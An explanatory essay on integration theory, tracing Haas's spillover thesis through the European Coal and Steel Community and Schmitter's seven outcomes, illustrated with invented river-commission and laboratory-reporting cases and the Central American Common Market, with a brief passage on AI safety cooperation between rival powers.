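# Spillback, spill-around and encapsulation: what narrow technical cooperation becomes when it does not spill over

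## Why was technical cooperation expected to grow into political cooperation?

Integration theory, a branch of political science, studies how separate states come to make decisions together. Its best-known claim dates from the 1950s, when six West European countries had just put their coal and steel industries under joint rules. The claim is that cooperation on a limited technical task creates pressure to cooperate on neighbouring tasks, and that after enough rounds the governments end up sharing political institutions as well. Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, called this process spillover. His student Philippe Schmitter later treated it as one of several possible outcomes, and not the most likely one. Haas himself also came to doubt the theory.

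### From Mitrany to Haas

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar, published a version of the idea before Haas, in the 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) traces his thinking to the failure of the League of Nations. Mitrany thought legal pacts between states were bound to fail because governments cared more about their immediate interests than about enforcing the pacts. Many of his contemporaries concluded that states should merge into a federation. Mitrany argued that a federation would repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale, and that a union of democracies could break up as soon as one member changed its constitution.

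Mitrany's own proposal was to keep states in place but work around them. Where people in several countries shared a need that no one country could meet alone, such as transport or currency exchange, governments would set up an agency for that need. Experts would run the agency, and its authority would come from the task and extend no further. As more of daily life came to depend on such agencies, frontiers and the quarrels over them would matter less. The view that joint work on practical tasks shifts loyalty away from states and so makes peace is called functionalism. Mitrany deliberately said little about what form the agencies should take because he expected practical necessity to settle that. He also left it rather unclear who would push for cooperation to extend from one agency to the next.

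In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), his study of the coal and steel arrangement, Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre with authority over the old states. He expected political parties, business associations, trade unions and the new centre's own officials to push this process forward. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, list the main ways Haas departed from Mitrany. Haas looked to the attitudes of elites and gave public opinion little weight, whereas Mitrany had looked to changes in popular support. Haas also thought that an organisation, once founded, could escape its founders' control, while Mitrany expected the task to determine the organisation's shape. Finally, Haas confined his theory to regions, where Mitrany had set no territorial limit.

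The result was neofunctionalism, a theory in which interest groups and the officials of common institutions push cooperation into new areas. Its assumptions about human nature are much less demanding than Mitrany's, since nobody has to feel grateful to an international agency or want a united Europe. A steelmakers' association lobbies the new authority because it makes rules about steel, and officials propose a wider mandate because they want more responsibility. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, describe this as the conversion of a technocratic vision into a political one, in which rival interests compete and collude and officials find the terms that reconcile them.

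Much of the theory therefore depends on bargaining. Haas thought that ordinary diplomacy tends towards the lowest common denominator, the most that the least willing government will accept. A common institution with its own staff can do better by putting together deals that cover several related subjects, so that each government concedes something and gains something else. Haas called this "upgrading common interests". He expected governments that had bargained this way a few times to revise their view of their own interests.

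### Spillover in coal and steel

Spillover is growth in both the scope and the level of cooperation, caused by pressures that earlier cooperation created. Scope is the range of subjects that the parties handle jointly, and level is how much authority over decisions they give to the joint arrangement.

Haas's example began in 1950, when the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed that France and Germany pool their coal and steel. Jean Monnet, the head of French economic planning, had drafted the plan. Germany's neighbours feared that it would again dominate steel, and by 1949 it was clear that the United States meant to restore a German state largely free of outside control. Monnet wanted to remove the risk of another Franco-German war, and he saw pooling coal and steel as an indirect way to do it, since any future war would need both. Ruggie and colleagues add that the industries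 were in decline, so governments had some reason to share the cost of shrinking them.

The European Coal and Steel Community started work in 1952 with France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as members. Its executive, the High Authority, could fine firms and withhold funds from them. A Council of national ministers, which the Dutch had insisted on, had to approve the Authority's policy measures, and a court settled disputes.

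If the six abolish tariffs on steel but their railways still charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel, the common market in steel exists only on paper. Anyone who wants it to work then has a reason to want common rules on transport too. This is functional spillover, in which two sectors are so closely connected that governments cannot integrate one without the other. Political spillover comes from the people affected. Firms and unions that have gained from the joint arrangement press their governments for more of it, and civil servants who keep meeting in its committees get used to looking for joint solutions. Cultivated spillover comes from the common institution's own staff, who broker package deals, seek the support of interest groups and expand their mandate.

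In 1958, six years after starting with coal and steel, the same six countries launched the European Economic Community, which covered their economies as a whole, and an atomic energy community, Euratom. Haas's book came out that year. For some time afterwards, events supported its argument, as the members completed their customs union ahead of schedule and made progress on a common agricultural policy.

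### Did the one cause the other?

The order of events does not show that the earlier cooperation caused the later expansion, as the theory requires. There are at least two other possible explanations. The same outside pressure, most obviously fear of Germany, could have produced both communities. Or the founders could have wanted the larger union all along and pursued it in stages, in which case the coal and steel arrangement was the first stage of a plan and created no new pressure. The second possibility is awkward for Haas, because Monnet did call the Schuman Plan a first step to a united Europe, and most of its supporters hoped it would be.

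*The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) looks for the spillover mechanism in the Community's fifty years and does not find it. The Community's rules were largely unenforced. France controlled its domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty, and Italy kept its exemptions past the five-year limit. By 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms ignored its rule requiring them to charge their published prices. It responded by allowing them to deviate by up to 2.5 per cent, but the Community's court struck this down as illegal. Railway rates continued to favour local producers, a problem that should have pushed the six member states into a common transport policy, but governments rejected a proposal for a transport community.

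A follower of Haas could answer some of this. Alter and Steinberg observe that the treaty did not reach the main sources of distortion, which were exchange rates, national regulation and cheap state loans to industry. This is close to what functional spillover predicts, which is that integrating one sector reveals that it cannot work by itself and so leads to integrating the whole economy. But gaps in the common market create pressure for further integration only if somebody wants that market to work. On Alter and Steinberg's evidence, the governments were content with separate national markets, and so were the firms, which did not want to compete.

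The step to the Economic Community also looks less like spillover when the level of authority is considered along with scope, because scope grew enormously while authority over any given subject arguably shrank. The High Authority could fine firms that broke the rules. The Commission, its counterpart in the new community, could only take a government to court, where the judges might declare that the government had failed to meet an obligation. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the members wanted less supranational authority in the new community than they had accepted in the old one.

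Atomic energy is harder to classify. Niemann and Schmitter count Euratom as spillover from coal and steel, while Alter and Steinberg say that governments refused an atomic energy union. But Alter and Steinberg also list Euratom's treaty among the three later proposed for merger, so they presumably mean that governments rejected a more ambitious scheme.

Steel's later history is a cleaner test, because the High Authority repeatedly asked for the same power. The treaty allowed it to set production quotas if the Council declared a "manifest crisis". In 1959, with coal prices falling, Germany, France and Italy refused to let it act. The Council agreed only in 1981, after seven years of worldwide steel glut and a series of expensive national rescues that had failed. Alter and Steinberg think it helped that the treaty then had about two decades left, because governments knew that the extraordinary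 powers they handed over would lapse. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in several countries asked for the same treatment and governments declined. Authority grew in response to an external shock and shrank once it had passed. Three decades of earlier cooperation seem to have supplied the legal instrument but little of the motive for using it.

The coal and steel arrangement still influenced what followed. Negotiators used its treaty as the template for the common market. They also kept a procedure that later proved very important, by which national courts refer questions to the European court. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority's weakness also made further integration easier to accept, because governments had seen that they could control such a body. Earlier cooperation can therefore make a later step easier when governments want it for other reasons, but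 this effect is much smaller than the one Haas described.

The theory is also hard to test because it is unclear how long to wait for spillover. Niemann and Schmitter report that Haas at first believed spillover to be automatic and predicted a political community before the end of the Economic Community's twelve-year transitional period. Ruggie and colleagues, who also include Schmitter, say that the theory had no timetable and that only careless readers found automatic spillover in it. Haas's 1958 book was probably bolder than the work that followed. If the theory allows expansion at any date, a lack of expansion so far cannot disprove it. But the theory would still be wrong if expansion came and the groups, officials and unsolved problems of the earlier arrangement had not caused it.

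### High politics, and cooperation on AI

Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) made the best-known objection to Haas. It argued that European governments would bargain away control of agriculture or trade for clear material benefits, but would keep control of foreign policy, national security and the use of force. Political scientists call economic, technical and welfare matters low politics, and security, sovereignty and national power high politics. Hoffmann thought that success in low politics has little or no effect on high politics. Haas denied that the line was so clear and expected Europe to cross it, according to the *Introduction* to a reissue of his *Beyond the Nation-State* (Ruggie et al., 2008). Coal and steel blur the line somewhat, since Monnet chose them for their role in making war.

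Haas nevertheless conceded a point that supports Hoffmann. He held that an international body solves problems best when its task is specific and separable from questions of national power and status. But governments can carry on such a task indefinitely without affecting national power, so the separability that makes cooperation possible may also keep it small.

Haas was also cautious about applying the theory outside Europe. In *International Integration*, Haas (1961) asked whether the methods developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Africa, Asia or the United Nations, and concluded that integration elsewhere would follow its own impulses. The theory assumes developed and varied economies, democratic governments, and interest groups free to organise across borders. When Haas studied the International Labour Organization, a worldwide body that sets labour standards, he found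 few of the effects his theory predicted. Its members had too little in common and could agree on little beyond neutral technical services.

Cooperation on AI safety between rival powers raises the old question under less favourable conditions. It covers narrow matters, such as warning each other of serious incidents caused by AI systems, exchanging methods for testing whether a system is dangerous, and agreeing rules on use, for instance that a human must decide on any launch of nuclear weapons. These arrangements leave each side free to build systems as powerful as it can. Limits on capabilities would take that freedom away, which is plainly a matter of high politics between rivals who regard AI as a source of military and economic strength. People ask whether the narrow work could lead to such limits because direct negotiation over them looks unpromising, and because limits would require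 things the narrow work might produce, such as agreed ways to measure what a system can do and officials on each side who have learned when to believe the other. However, rivals usually have no High Authority to broker package deals and few interest groups that span the divide. A later agreement on limits would not by itself prove spillover, because an accident might have frightened both governments into signing it even if they had never exchanged warnings or test methods.

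## Which outcomes did Schmitter distinguish besides spillover?

In his early work, Haas explained at length how cooperation expands but wrote little about what else can happen to it. Philippe Schmitter filled this gap in papers from 1967 to 1970, which came mostly out of his research on Latin America, and returned to the subject in 2002. He ended up with seven possible moves, including spillover. The full set is more useful than the single term because it separates cooperation that covers more subjects from cooperation that binds governments more tightly, which people easily confuse. But Schmitter used several of the terms in more than one sense, so two readers can apply the same word to the same agreement and mean different things.

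### From two terms to seven

In September 1967 Schmitter gave a conference paper in Chicago on Central America, where several small states had set up a common market. A review article, *Central American Integration: The Paradox of Success* (1970), cites it as "The Process of Central American Integration: Spill-Over or Spill-Around?", so he was apparently choosing between two outcomes at the time. By 1970 he had a third, encapsulation, which he included in the title of another article, *Central American Integration: Spill-Over, Spill-Around or Encapsulation?* (1970).

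Between these two works, Schmitter (1969) published a short theoretical note, *Three Neo-Functional Hypotheses About International Integration*. It started from a list of conditions that he and Haas had drawn up for judging the political effects of agreements to lower economic barriers between states. The name of its spill-over hypothesis is misleading. As Schmitter (2002) words it in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, the hypothesis holds only that members frustrated by cooperation will look for other means to the same goals, and will therefore reconsider the scope and level of cooperation, possibly downwards. Malamud (2005), in *Spillover in European and South American Integration*, credits Schmitter's 1969 work with the whole scheme of scope and level, but lists six moves and leaves out encapsulation. The version with seven moves comes from Schmitter (1970), in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration*.

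Schmitter added these terms so that the theory could be used to compare regions. Outside Western Europe, the conditions that the theory took for granted varied, so the outcomes had to vary too. As he puts it, "Any comprehensive theory of integration should potentially be a theory of disintegration." He adds, with some bitterness, that the 1970 article "passed virtually ignored" and that he knows of nobody who ever used it. Anyone applying the scheme now therefore lacks a large set of classified cases that would settle how the terms work in practice.

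### The plane of scope and level

In Schmitter's account, governments decide scope and level at the same time, but the two need not change together. The scheme can therefore be drawn as a plane, with scope increasing from left to right and level from bottom to top. The axes cross at the arrangement's position just before a crisis. Afterwards the arrangement may lie anywhere on the plane, and each outcome is named for the direction of the move.

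The definitions below follow *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010), a set of seminar slides that takes them from a 1971 reprint of Schmitter's article. The examples are invented and concern a commission through which neighbouring states manage flood warnings and shipping on a shared river. At first, the commission issues the warnings itself and recommends rules on both subjects, but it cannot impose those rules.

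| Strategy | Scope | Level | What happens to the river commission (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Rises | Rises | It takes on fishing as well, and all its rules become binding. |
| Spill-around | Rises | Roughly constant | It takes on fishing, where it can again only recommend. |
| Build-up | Roughly constant | Rises | Its rules on floods and shipping become binding, and it gets no new subject. |
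| Retrench | Falls | Rises | Its flood rules become binding, and shipping goes back to the governments. |
| Muddle-about | Rises | Falls | It may now discuss farming and tourism, but every government must approve a recommendation before it goes out. |
| Spillback | Falls | Falls | It loses shipping, and the governments must approve each flood warning. |
| Encapsulation | Roughly constant | Roughly constant | After failing to predict a flood, it installs better gauges and carries on. |

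The words "roughly constant" refer to what Schmitter called the zone of indifference, an area in the middle of the plane for changes too small to count. Almost every revision of an agreement alters somebody's authority slightly, if only by moving a deadline, so without this zone hardly any case would qualify as growth in scope at a constant level. Spill-around is growth in scope while any change in level is too small to count. If the changes in both are that small, the result is encapsulation, so Stumpf labels the central area as both the zone of indifference and encapsulation. Her drawing has plus and minus signs on the axes but no figures, so each coder (a researcher who assigns cases to categories) has to decide how large a change must be before it counts.

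Scope and level can each rise, fall or stay roughly constant, which makes nine combinations, but Schmitter named only seven. He has no term for governments that drop a subject and leave their cooperation on the others unchanged, or for governments that keep every subject but take back some authority. The second gap is the bigger problem, because a government that has become less committed to an agreement will often find it easier to ignore the joint body than to renounce a subject in public. Neither case fits Schmitter's definition of spillback, which requires both scope and level to fall, although in 2002 he does write of responses that are negative "in either scope or level or both". A retreat on one dimension may also be much easier to reverse than a retreat on both, so it seems better to say which one fell.

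Schmitter uses his terms both for one government's strategy and for the result when several governments' strategies meet, so a move on the plane could represent either. If one river state wants binding rules and another wants to leave, the commission may come out of the crisis unchanged although no government wanted that. A single government may also be divided. In a footnote, Schmitter records that two colleagues, Joseph Nye and Leon Lindberg, thought he had treated governments as unified for too long in the process. From here on, the terms refer to the joint result unless the text names a particular government's aim.

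Schmitter's unit of analysis is the decision cycle, which begins with a crisis. Cooperation may have disappointed its members, divided its benefits in a way that some of them will not accept, or produced side-effects that they can no longer ignore. Trouble from outside can also start a cycle. The members then reconsider scope and level, and the next cycle starts from whatever they decide. A cycle may last for years. In 2002 Schmitter counted "as many as five" in European integration after its founding phase. An ordinary year of meetings and exchanged papers is therefore not a cycle, and it has no outcome to classify. Schmitter even wrote that a process which no longer generates crises or responds to them has disintegrated. That is surely too strong, since a postal agreement can run quietly for decades without falling apart. But his scheme does imply that we can conclude little from an arrangement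 that no crisis has yet tested.

Schmitter thought some moves were easier than others. Spill-around attracts governments because there are always plenty of uncontroversial subjects that they have not yet tried to handle together. Build-up is harder when the organisation is new, because it has no record to justify giving it more power. It becomes more likely once a competent organisation has settled into a routine, if a change in its one sector then affects the members strongly but unequally. Governments lose least from spillback early on, before they have invested much in the arrangement. It typically happens when one country defects and so halts cooperation for everyone. Schmitter considered encapsulation the most likely of the seven, since governments tend to settle for the least that meets their common aims.

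### Words that shifted

Even the meaning of spillover was never quite stable. Niemann and Schmitter report that early writers used the word both as shorthand for any further integration and as the name of the force that drives integration. The first use leaves the theory without content, because every expansion then counts as spillover whatever caused it. Malamud also defines the term in two ways within a single paper. In his abstract, spillover means that members increase the scope of their commitments, the level, or both, which would include spill-around and build-up. In his main text, scope and level must increase together.

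The meaning of muddle-about changed more. In 1970 it meant that members let officials "debate, suggest, and expostulate" on a variety of issues while reducing the officials' capacity to decide anything. By 2002 Schmitter was using it for members who try to survive a crisis without changing their institutions, which is hard to distinguish from encapsulation. The older meaning is worth keeping because none of the other terms covers the familiar case of a forum whose agenda gets longer while its influence declines.

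The difference is less obvious for spill-around and causes more trouble. On the plane, spill-around means more scope at the same level, which a single organisation can gain by taking on new subjects. In the 2002 text, Schmitter also describes it as a pattern of institutions, a proliferation of "functionally specialized, independent, but strictly intergovernmental organizations". Each of these bodies does one job and can do only what its member governments have agreed to. Central America in the 1960s had several specialised bodies that might fit this description, including a regional bank, a clearing house and a research institute.

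Suppose the river states set up a separate fisheries council. This is encapsulation if we follow the river commission, which does what it always did, but spill-around if we follow the states, which now handle three subjects together instead of two. Since scope counts what the parties handle jointly, we should follow the states, whether they add a subject to an existing body or create a new one. In the rest of the text, spill-around therefore means the move on the plane. Creating many specialised bodies is one way it can happen, but their existence doesn't prove it, since a new body may duplicate an old one without adding a subject, or may receive more authority than the old one ever had.

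Schmitter uses "encapsulation" in three senses and switches freely between them. The first is a choice by members to respond to a particular crisis with marginal changes. The second is a condition the arrangement settles into, in which a self-contained organisation provides a service, takes on no new tasks and does not reduce its members' sovereignty. He thought this was the normal result of cooperation between states, and said that hundreds if not thousands of such arrangements exist. The third is what members do after they have settled on a minimal solution, when they "seek to seal the regional organization off as much as possible from its environment".

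These do not always occur together. Members may choose marginal changes in one crisis and spillover in the next, so that the arrangement never comes to rest. They may also make only marginal changes for decades while the arrangement stays exposed to quarrels between them. The state of rest is not necessarily final either, because Schmitter names a competent but encapsulated organisation as a good candidate for build-up.

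From here on, encapsulation means that an arrangement keeps doing its original task with marginal changes and that wider politics does not reach it. This definition combines the condition of rest with the sealing-off, so it requires two kinds of evidence. The plane can show that scope and level have hardly moved, but evidence of insulation has to come from how the arrangement fares when the parties fall out over something else. If the river states quarrel about a border and the flood warnings still arrive on time, that is evidence of insulation, but if one state stops the warnings in protest, the commission was not insulated, however little its mandate had changed. A single marginal revision is a case of Schmitter's strategy, so the coding below labels it encapsulation, but showing that an arrangement is encapsulated in the full sense requires a longer record.

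### An invented agreement, coded three times

In a hypothetical example, two neighbouring states, A and B, agree to report accidents to each other from laboratories that work with dangerous germs. They have no joint staff, so level here means how far the agreement binds each government, on a scale from 0 to 3. At 0, a state reports only if it chooses to. At 1, it must report but may withhold a report on security grounds. At 2, it must report without exception, and at 3, a joint panel may also inspect the laboratories. Scope is the number of kinds of laboratory the agreement covers.

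| Date | What the states agree | Scope | Level | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Each must report accidents in germ laboratories within 30 days, but may withhold a report on security grounds. | 1 | 1 | None, as there is nothing to compare |
| Year 3 | After a late report from B, they cut the deadline to 14 days and adopt a common form. | 1 | 1 | Encapsulation |
| Year 6 | After an explosion at a chemical laboratory near the border, they add chemical and radiation laboratories on the same terms. | 3 | 1 | Spill-around |
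| Year 9 | After B finds that A has concealed an accident, they create a panel that may inspect a laboratory without permission. A agrees on condition that radiation laboratories, some of them military, leave the agreement. | 2 | 3 | Retrench |

A second coder could dispute every one of these labels without making a mistake. In the revision of year 3, for example, a deadline of 14 days binds a government more tightly than one of 30, but the scale from 0 to 3 is too coarse to show the difference. A coder with a finer scale and a narrower zone of indifference would call this revision build-up.

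In year 6 the disagreement would be about how to count subjects, for which Schmitter discusses two methods. Lindberg had proposed a checklist of about 22 issue areas, ranging from external relations to social and cultural matters. Schmitter preferred to list each member state's ministries, agencies and semi-public institutes and ask how far each stood, politically, from the original joint work. Lindberg's areas are so broad that all three kinds of laboratory might well fall under the same one, and the revision would then be a second case of encapsulation. Under Schmitter's method, the result depends on who does the work. If A has one safety agency for all laboratories, whereas in B the labour ministry and the nuclear regulator must now join in, scope has grown for B and hardly at all for A. Schmitter rightly thought it an advantage that his method reveals such asymmetries, but it does not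 give a single answer for the agreement as a whole.

Year 9 is hard to code because what the parties do can differ from the agreement's wording. Stumpf includes a diagram that distinguishes the wording of treaties from de facto practice. Suppose A delays the inspectors' visas and the panel visits nobody in its first two years. A coder who reads the text would still classify the change as retrench, but one who goes by practice would find that level has stayed at 1 while the agreement has lost a subject, which is one of the two combinations that Schmitter doesn't name.

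Schmitter tried to measure level with a scale of 44 yes-or-no features that an international organisation might have. The scale was reliable, but he concluded that its steps were too large to follow the authority of a single organisation over time, and that it was good only for rough comparisons between organisations. Since the seven strategies all describe change over time, even his best instrument could not measure the changes that distinguish them. Three decades later he wrote that unclear definitions, and the lack of any rule for combining many observations into a single score, had made agreement between researchers poor, and that the problem had probably got worse. Stumpf says that the theory cannot be put into measurable form. That may be fair for the theory as a whole, with its long list of interacting variables, but the seven terms can still be useful if whoever applies them states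 the dates, the unit and the meaning of level in advance, and accepts that borderline cases will remain.

The label depends on which two dates are compared. Between year 0 and year 9, the agreement's scope grew from one kind of laboratory to two, and its level rose from 1 to 3. Because both rose, the overall change is spillover, even though none of the three revisions was spillover on its own.

The current terms of an agreement therefore don't show which of the seven outcomes has occurred. Two other states, C and D, might have an agreement with exactly the terms that A and B reached in year 9. If C and D signed it last week, they have not yet moved from an earlier position, so none of the seven applies. If they once had a joint panel with the power to close any laboratory, and have since cut their agreement down to these terms, they have gone through spillback.

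A label also doesn't show what caused a change. Spillover in Haas's sense requires that pressures from the earlier cooperation produced the growth. In the invented case, the inspection panel meets this requirement reasonably well, since B could complain of a concealed report only because there was a duty to report. The chemical laboratories probably don't meet it. An explosion near the border would have alarmed both governments even if they had never exchanged a report, although the existing agreement gave them something convenient to extend. Schmitter says that if an organisation's role changes without any prior rise in tensions, one can hardly call the change a functional consequence.

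The founding of the European Economic Community in 1958 raises the same difficulties in a real case. Scope certainly rose. But if level means authority over a given subject, and Alter and Steinberg are right that the new Commission had less of it than the High Authority, then the most famous example of spillover is a case of muddle-about under Schmitter's definitions. It still counts as spillover if level means total authority over all subjects, because modest powers over a whole economy may amount to more than strong powers over steel. Steel considered separately is a case of build-up, because when governments finally let the High Authority's successor impose production quotas, they gave it much more power in practice but no new subject. The treaty had provided for such quotas since the 1950s, though, so a coder who goes by the text would find no change in level.

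## Why did Schmitter expect encapsulation, and did his cases bear him out?

The seven labels describe a move only after governments have made it. Schmitter also wanted to predict which move they would make, so he had to explain why governments reopen an agreement and what guides their choice. On his account, most of them end up with encapsulation. He worked out much of this by studying the Central American common market of the 1960s. Honduras, one of its five members, abandoned free trade with the others in December 1970, about a year and a half after a war with El Salvador. The case supports him on which kind of member leaves and why, but less clearly than it first appears to, because much of the damage to the market came from the war, which his theory did not account for.

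### How a joint task produces a crisis

In Schmitter's account, governments first create a permanent institution to pursue a limited common aim. Pursuing that aim then causes new difficulties, which he calls contradictions. He identifies four, and the invented river commission can illustrate them all.

Suppose the commission persuades its members to dredge a deeper channel. Trade will move to the ports best placed to use it, which raises the problem of equity, because nobody can guarantee beforehand that the countries will gain about equally. The members will also struggle to keep shipping separate from other subjects, since larger ships need larger docks and better railways, and dredging ruins the fishing. Schmitter calls this *engrenage*, French for the meshing of gears, or roughly "entanglement". The members may also depend on outsiders, such as a foreign bank that pays for the dredging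 and wants a say in how they spend the money.

The remaining contradiction is envy. The commission's traffic figures let each government see how fast its neighbours' ports are growing, so a country that is better off than before may still resent a neighbour that gained more. In the notes to his 1970 article, Schmitter suggests calling this "Anderson's paradox", after Charles Anderson, who had written on Latin American politics. Unlike the equity problem, envy can arise even if the countries' shares stay the same, as long as cooperation makes them easier to compare.

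If the institution has the money and flexibility to deal with its difficulties, and the members still get roughly what they wanted, they have no reason to change anything. The institution can then go on indefinitely, which is one route to encapsulation. If the results disappoint the members badly enough, a crisis opens a new decision cycle, and whatever they choose then creates new difficulties for the next cycle.

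Schmitter says that governments cannot keep issues apart for long in an interdependent world, yet he also thinks that the world is full of organisations that have kept to one task for decades. These claims seem contradictory, but both can hold because most organisations start with a narrow subject or very modest powers, so their work has little effect on anything else. A commission that only issues flood warnings, for example, will not harm fishing. Such organisations avoid both the pressure to expand and the danger of a serious quarrel, because both come from work of some consequence.

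### Why governments usually stop at the minimum

Schmitter's main prediction was that governments would settle for the minimum and then seal it off. He called this the hypothesis of natural entropy, after the tendency of physical systems to run down. It holds that all integration drifts towards a state of rest unless an unintended result or outside event disturbs it.

A settled arrangement also acquires defenders. Its clients are content with the services they get and do not want to risk them for larger, less certain gains. The few officials who have learned to work together are attached to their procedures, and outside powers have stopped objecting. Haas had expected clients and officials of this kind to push for expansion, whereas Schmitter expected them to protect what they had. Schmitter thought officials would promote new policies more actively where their institution already had a wide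 mandate and real powers. If so, the officials of a small and weak body, who most need to push for expansion, are the least likely to do it.

Expansion also gets harder as it proceeds. Each new subject or power affects more people, some of whom will lose out, and a matter that a few specialists used to settle becomes a public controversy. Schmitter called this politicisation. He thought a wider public might eventually shift its loyalty to the common institution, but only in exceptional circumstances. Normally, national officials prefer to stop because they have more to lose and a larger audience.

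Schmitter also made a claim that seems to conflict with natural entropy. In the passage on entropy, he writes that encapsulation is the most likely choice in any decision cycle. Later in the same text, he writes that spillover is the most likely choice in what he calls priming cycles, which come after the initial cycles, once cross-border interest groups, a sense of regional identity and the institution's own officials have begun to influence governments. The two claims are compatible only if entropy describes all arrangements and spillover describes the few that survive their early crises, as the European Community did. He does say that most never get that far. But a reader who overlooks this qualification can cite Schmitter for either prediction, and it isn't clear at the outset which group a new arrangement will belong to.

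### The equity rule

A member's response to a crisis depends largely on whether it thinks its return is fair compared with what it expected and what its partners receive. Satisfied members reconsider their position only if less satisfied partners force them to, and they eventually opt for encapsulation. Mildly dissatisfied members usually want more cooperation, either in new areas where they might do better or through a stronger centre that can redistribute the gains. Strongly dissatisfied members want to reduce the scope of cooperation, the authority of the centre, or both.

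Suppose each river state expected the new channel to be worth 10. If all of them get about 10, they leave the commission as it is. A state that gets 7 might ask for a joint railway to bring trade to its ports, or for a fund into which the others pay. A state that gets 1 will probably stop contributing. The rule is attractive because it explains both expansion and collapse with a single variable. It also reverses part of Haas's argument, because Schmitter expected demands for more cooperation to come from moderately disappointed members, while Haas expected them from the firms and unions that had gained, which in Schmitter's version hold expansion back if they are satisfied.

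Schmitter never says where mild dissatisfaction ends, so we cannot use his rule to predict whether a state that gets 4 will ask for a fund or walk out. If we infer strong dissatisfaction from the walkout itself, no case could disprove the rule.

In Schmitter's account, the government most likely to leave cares a great deal about how its gains compare with other members' but has little else to tie it to the arrangement. Few of its interest groups have organised across borders, its citizens feel little regional identity, and membership adds nothing to its standing abroad. He suspected that these conditions multiply each other's effect, so a government with a grievance and no cross-border groups to restrain it is much more likely to leave than either fact alone would suggest.

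Spillback is also easiest early on, and not only because little money has been spent. Few people yet depend on the benefits, and leaving does not yet look like betraying a cause. Although a modest arrangement gives governments little to quarrel over, they also lose little by abandoning it, so a modest start is not necessarily a safe one.

Good results can also cause trouble if they come too fast. Schmitter took from Joseph Nye, another student of regional integration, the idea that support for integration rises with change only up to a point. More trade goes with more cross-border groups and more willingness to cooperate, but if the change is too fast, officials cannot process it or judge what it means for their country, and they become defensive. Schmitter thought this especially important in poorer countries, because his fieldwork had persuaded him that governments there could absorb only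 a limited amount of change, even change they had asked for.

### The Central American Common Market

Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Costa Rica each had too few customers to support much industry. In the 1950s the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, under the economist Raúl Prebisch, encouraged them to trade freely among themselves behind a common tariff and to agree on how to divide new factories among them. In 1958 they accepted free trade in 239 groups of products, with the rest to follow over ten years. The United States wanted free trade to be the rule from the outset, disliked the plan to allocate factories, and offered money for a version closer to its own views.

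The General Treaty of December 1960 was a compromise between the two designs. Its text, *Central American Economic Integration* (1960), committed the members to a customs union and to a common market fully operating within five years. They also set up a permanent secretariat and a regional development bank. Scope and level both rose compared with the 1958 agreement, so this counts as spillover on Schmitter's plane. It probably isn't spillover in Haas's sense, because the decisive push came from Washington and earlier Central American cooperation had hardly had time to create any pressure. Dependence on outsiders, which Schmitter lists among the consequences of cooperation, existed before the common market opened.

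Trade then grew very quickly. The five sold each other about $33 million of goods in 1960. *Grado de integración obtenido por el Mercado Común Centroamericano*, a review of the market's first five years, puts the 1965 figure at $128.4 million, although planners had not expected to reach $100 million until 1967 or 1968. *Central American Integration* reports that El Salvador alone exported $84.7 million to its partners in 1968, more than two and a half times what all five had traded in 1960.

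Meanwhile the governments created one specialised body after another. They had a clearing house for payments by 1963 and a monetary council by 1964, and during the decade they added organisations for telecommunications, air navigation, shipping and railways. American aid paid for much of this. Cooperation spread to more subjects, but the new bodies got little power over governments, so spill-around is the best label for these years.

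Authority shrank on the hardest subject, the allocation of factories. The plan gave an approved firm a near-monopoly of the regional market, and governments quarrelled over who would get the plants. Only two firms ever won approval. One made tyres in Guatemala, and when a rival tyre plant opened in Costa Rica in the middle of the decade, the governments in effect gave up the scheme. It was the instrument best suited to preventing unequal gains, but it failed because the members could not agree on how to share the gains.

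In June 1968 the members responded to shortages of foreign currency with the San José Protocol, which provided for emergency measures including a 30 per cent stabilisation tax. Going by the dates in *Diez años de integración económica centroamericana* (2021), Nicaragua took a month to deposit its ratification, Honduras nine months and Costa Rica more than two years. The protocol barely changed who decided what, so it is closest to encapsulation.

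### Honduras leaves

Honduras and Nicaragua bought more from the common market than they sold to it, while Guatemala and El Salvador did the reverse. By 1968, according to *Masterminding the Mini-Market*, an account of American aid to the common market, Guatemala produced 34.2 per cent of the region's value added in manufacturing. El Salvador had a surplus of $17.2 million with its partners that year, of which $8.1 million came from Honduras. It sold Hondurans manufactured goods and bought much of its staple food from them. Because the common tariff kept out cheaper consumer goods from elsewhere, Hondurans were in effect paying higher prices so that their neighbours could industrialise. Salvadoran firms were also investing conspicuously in Honduras, and by the mid-1960s many Hondurans were boycotting Salvadoran products.

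The other members tried to compensate Honduras. From 1962 Honduras could offer new factories more generous tax breaks than its richer neighbours could, and in 1969 it won an extension of this privilege. The equity rule predicts such a response to mild dissatisfaction. These concessions were not enough, though it is hard to say what would have been.

The war began as a quarrel over land. Over three decades, about 300,000 people had moved from crowded El Salvador across an unmarked border into Honduras. In June 1969 the Honduran government began to expel Salvadorans from land it wanted for its agrarian reform, and spectators fought at two football matches between the countries. In July the Salvadoran army invaded. The fighting lasted four days and killed about 2,000 people. The two governments then broke off trade and diplomatic relations for a decade, and the common market's governing councils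 stopped meeting.

Throughout 1970 the five economy ministers tried to agree on interim rules for running the market while they redesigned it. The FCO's *Economic integration in Latin America* (1970), a British foreign ministry file, contains a draft that the market's secretariat prepared in December. The draft reads almost like an application of Schmitter's rule for the mildly dissatisfied. Under it, the members would have adopted common policies for industry and agriculture, planned steel, paper and petrochemical plants together, and set up a fund to correct unequal development. One stated aim was to keep every member participating voluntarily. But the section for the fund's rules contained only the word "pending".

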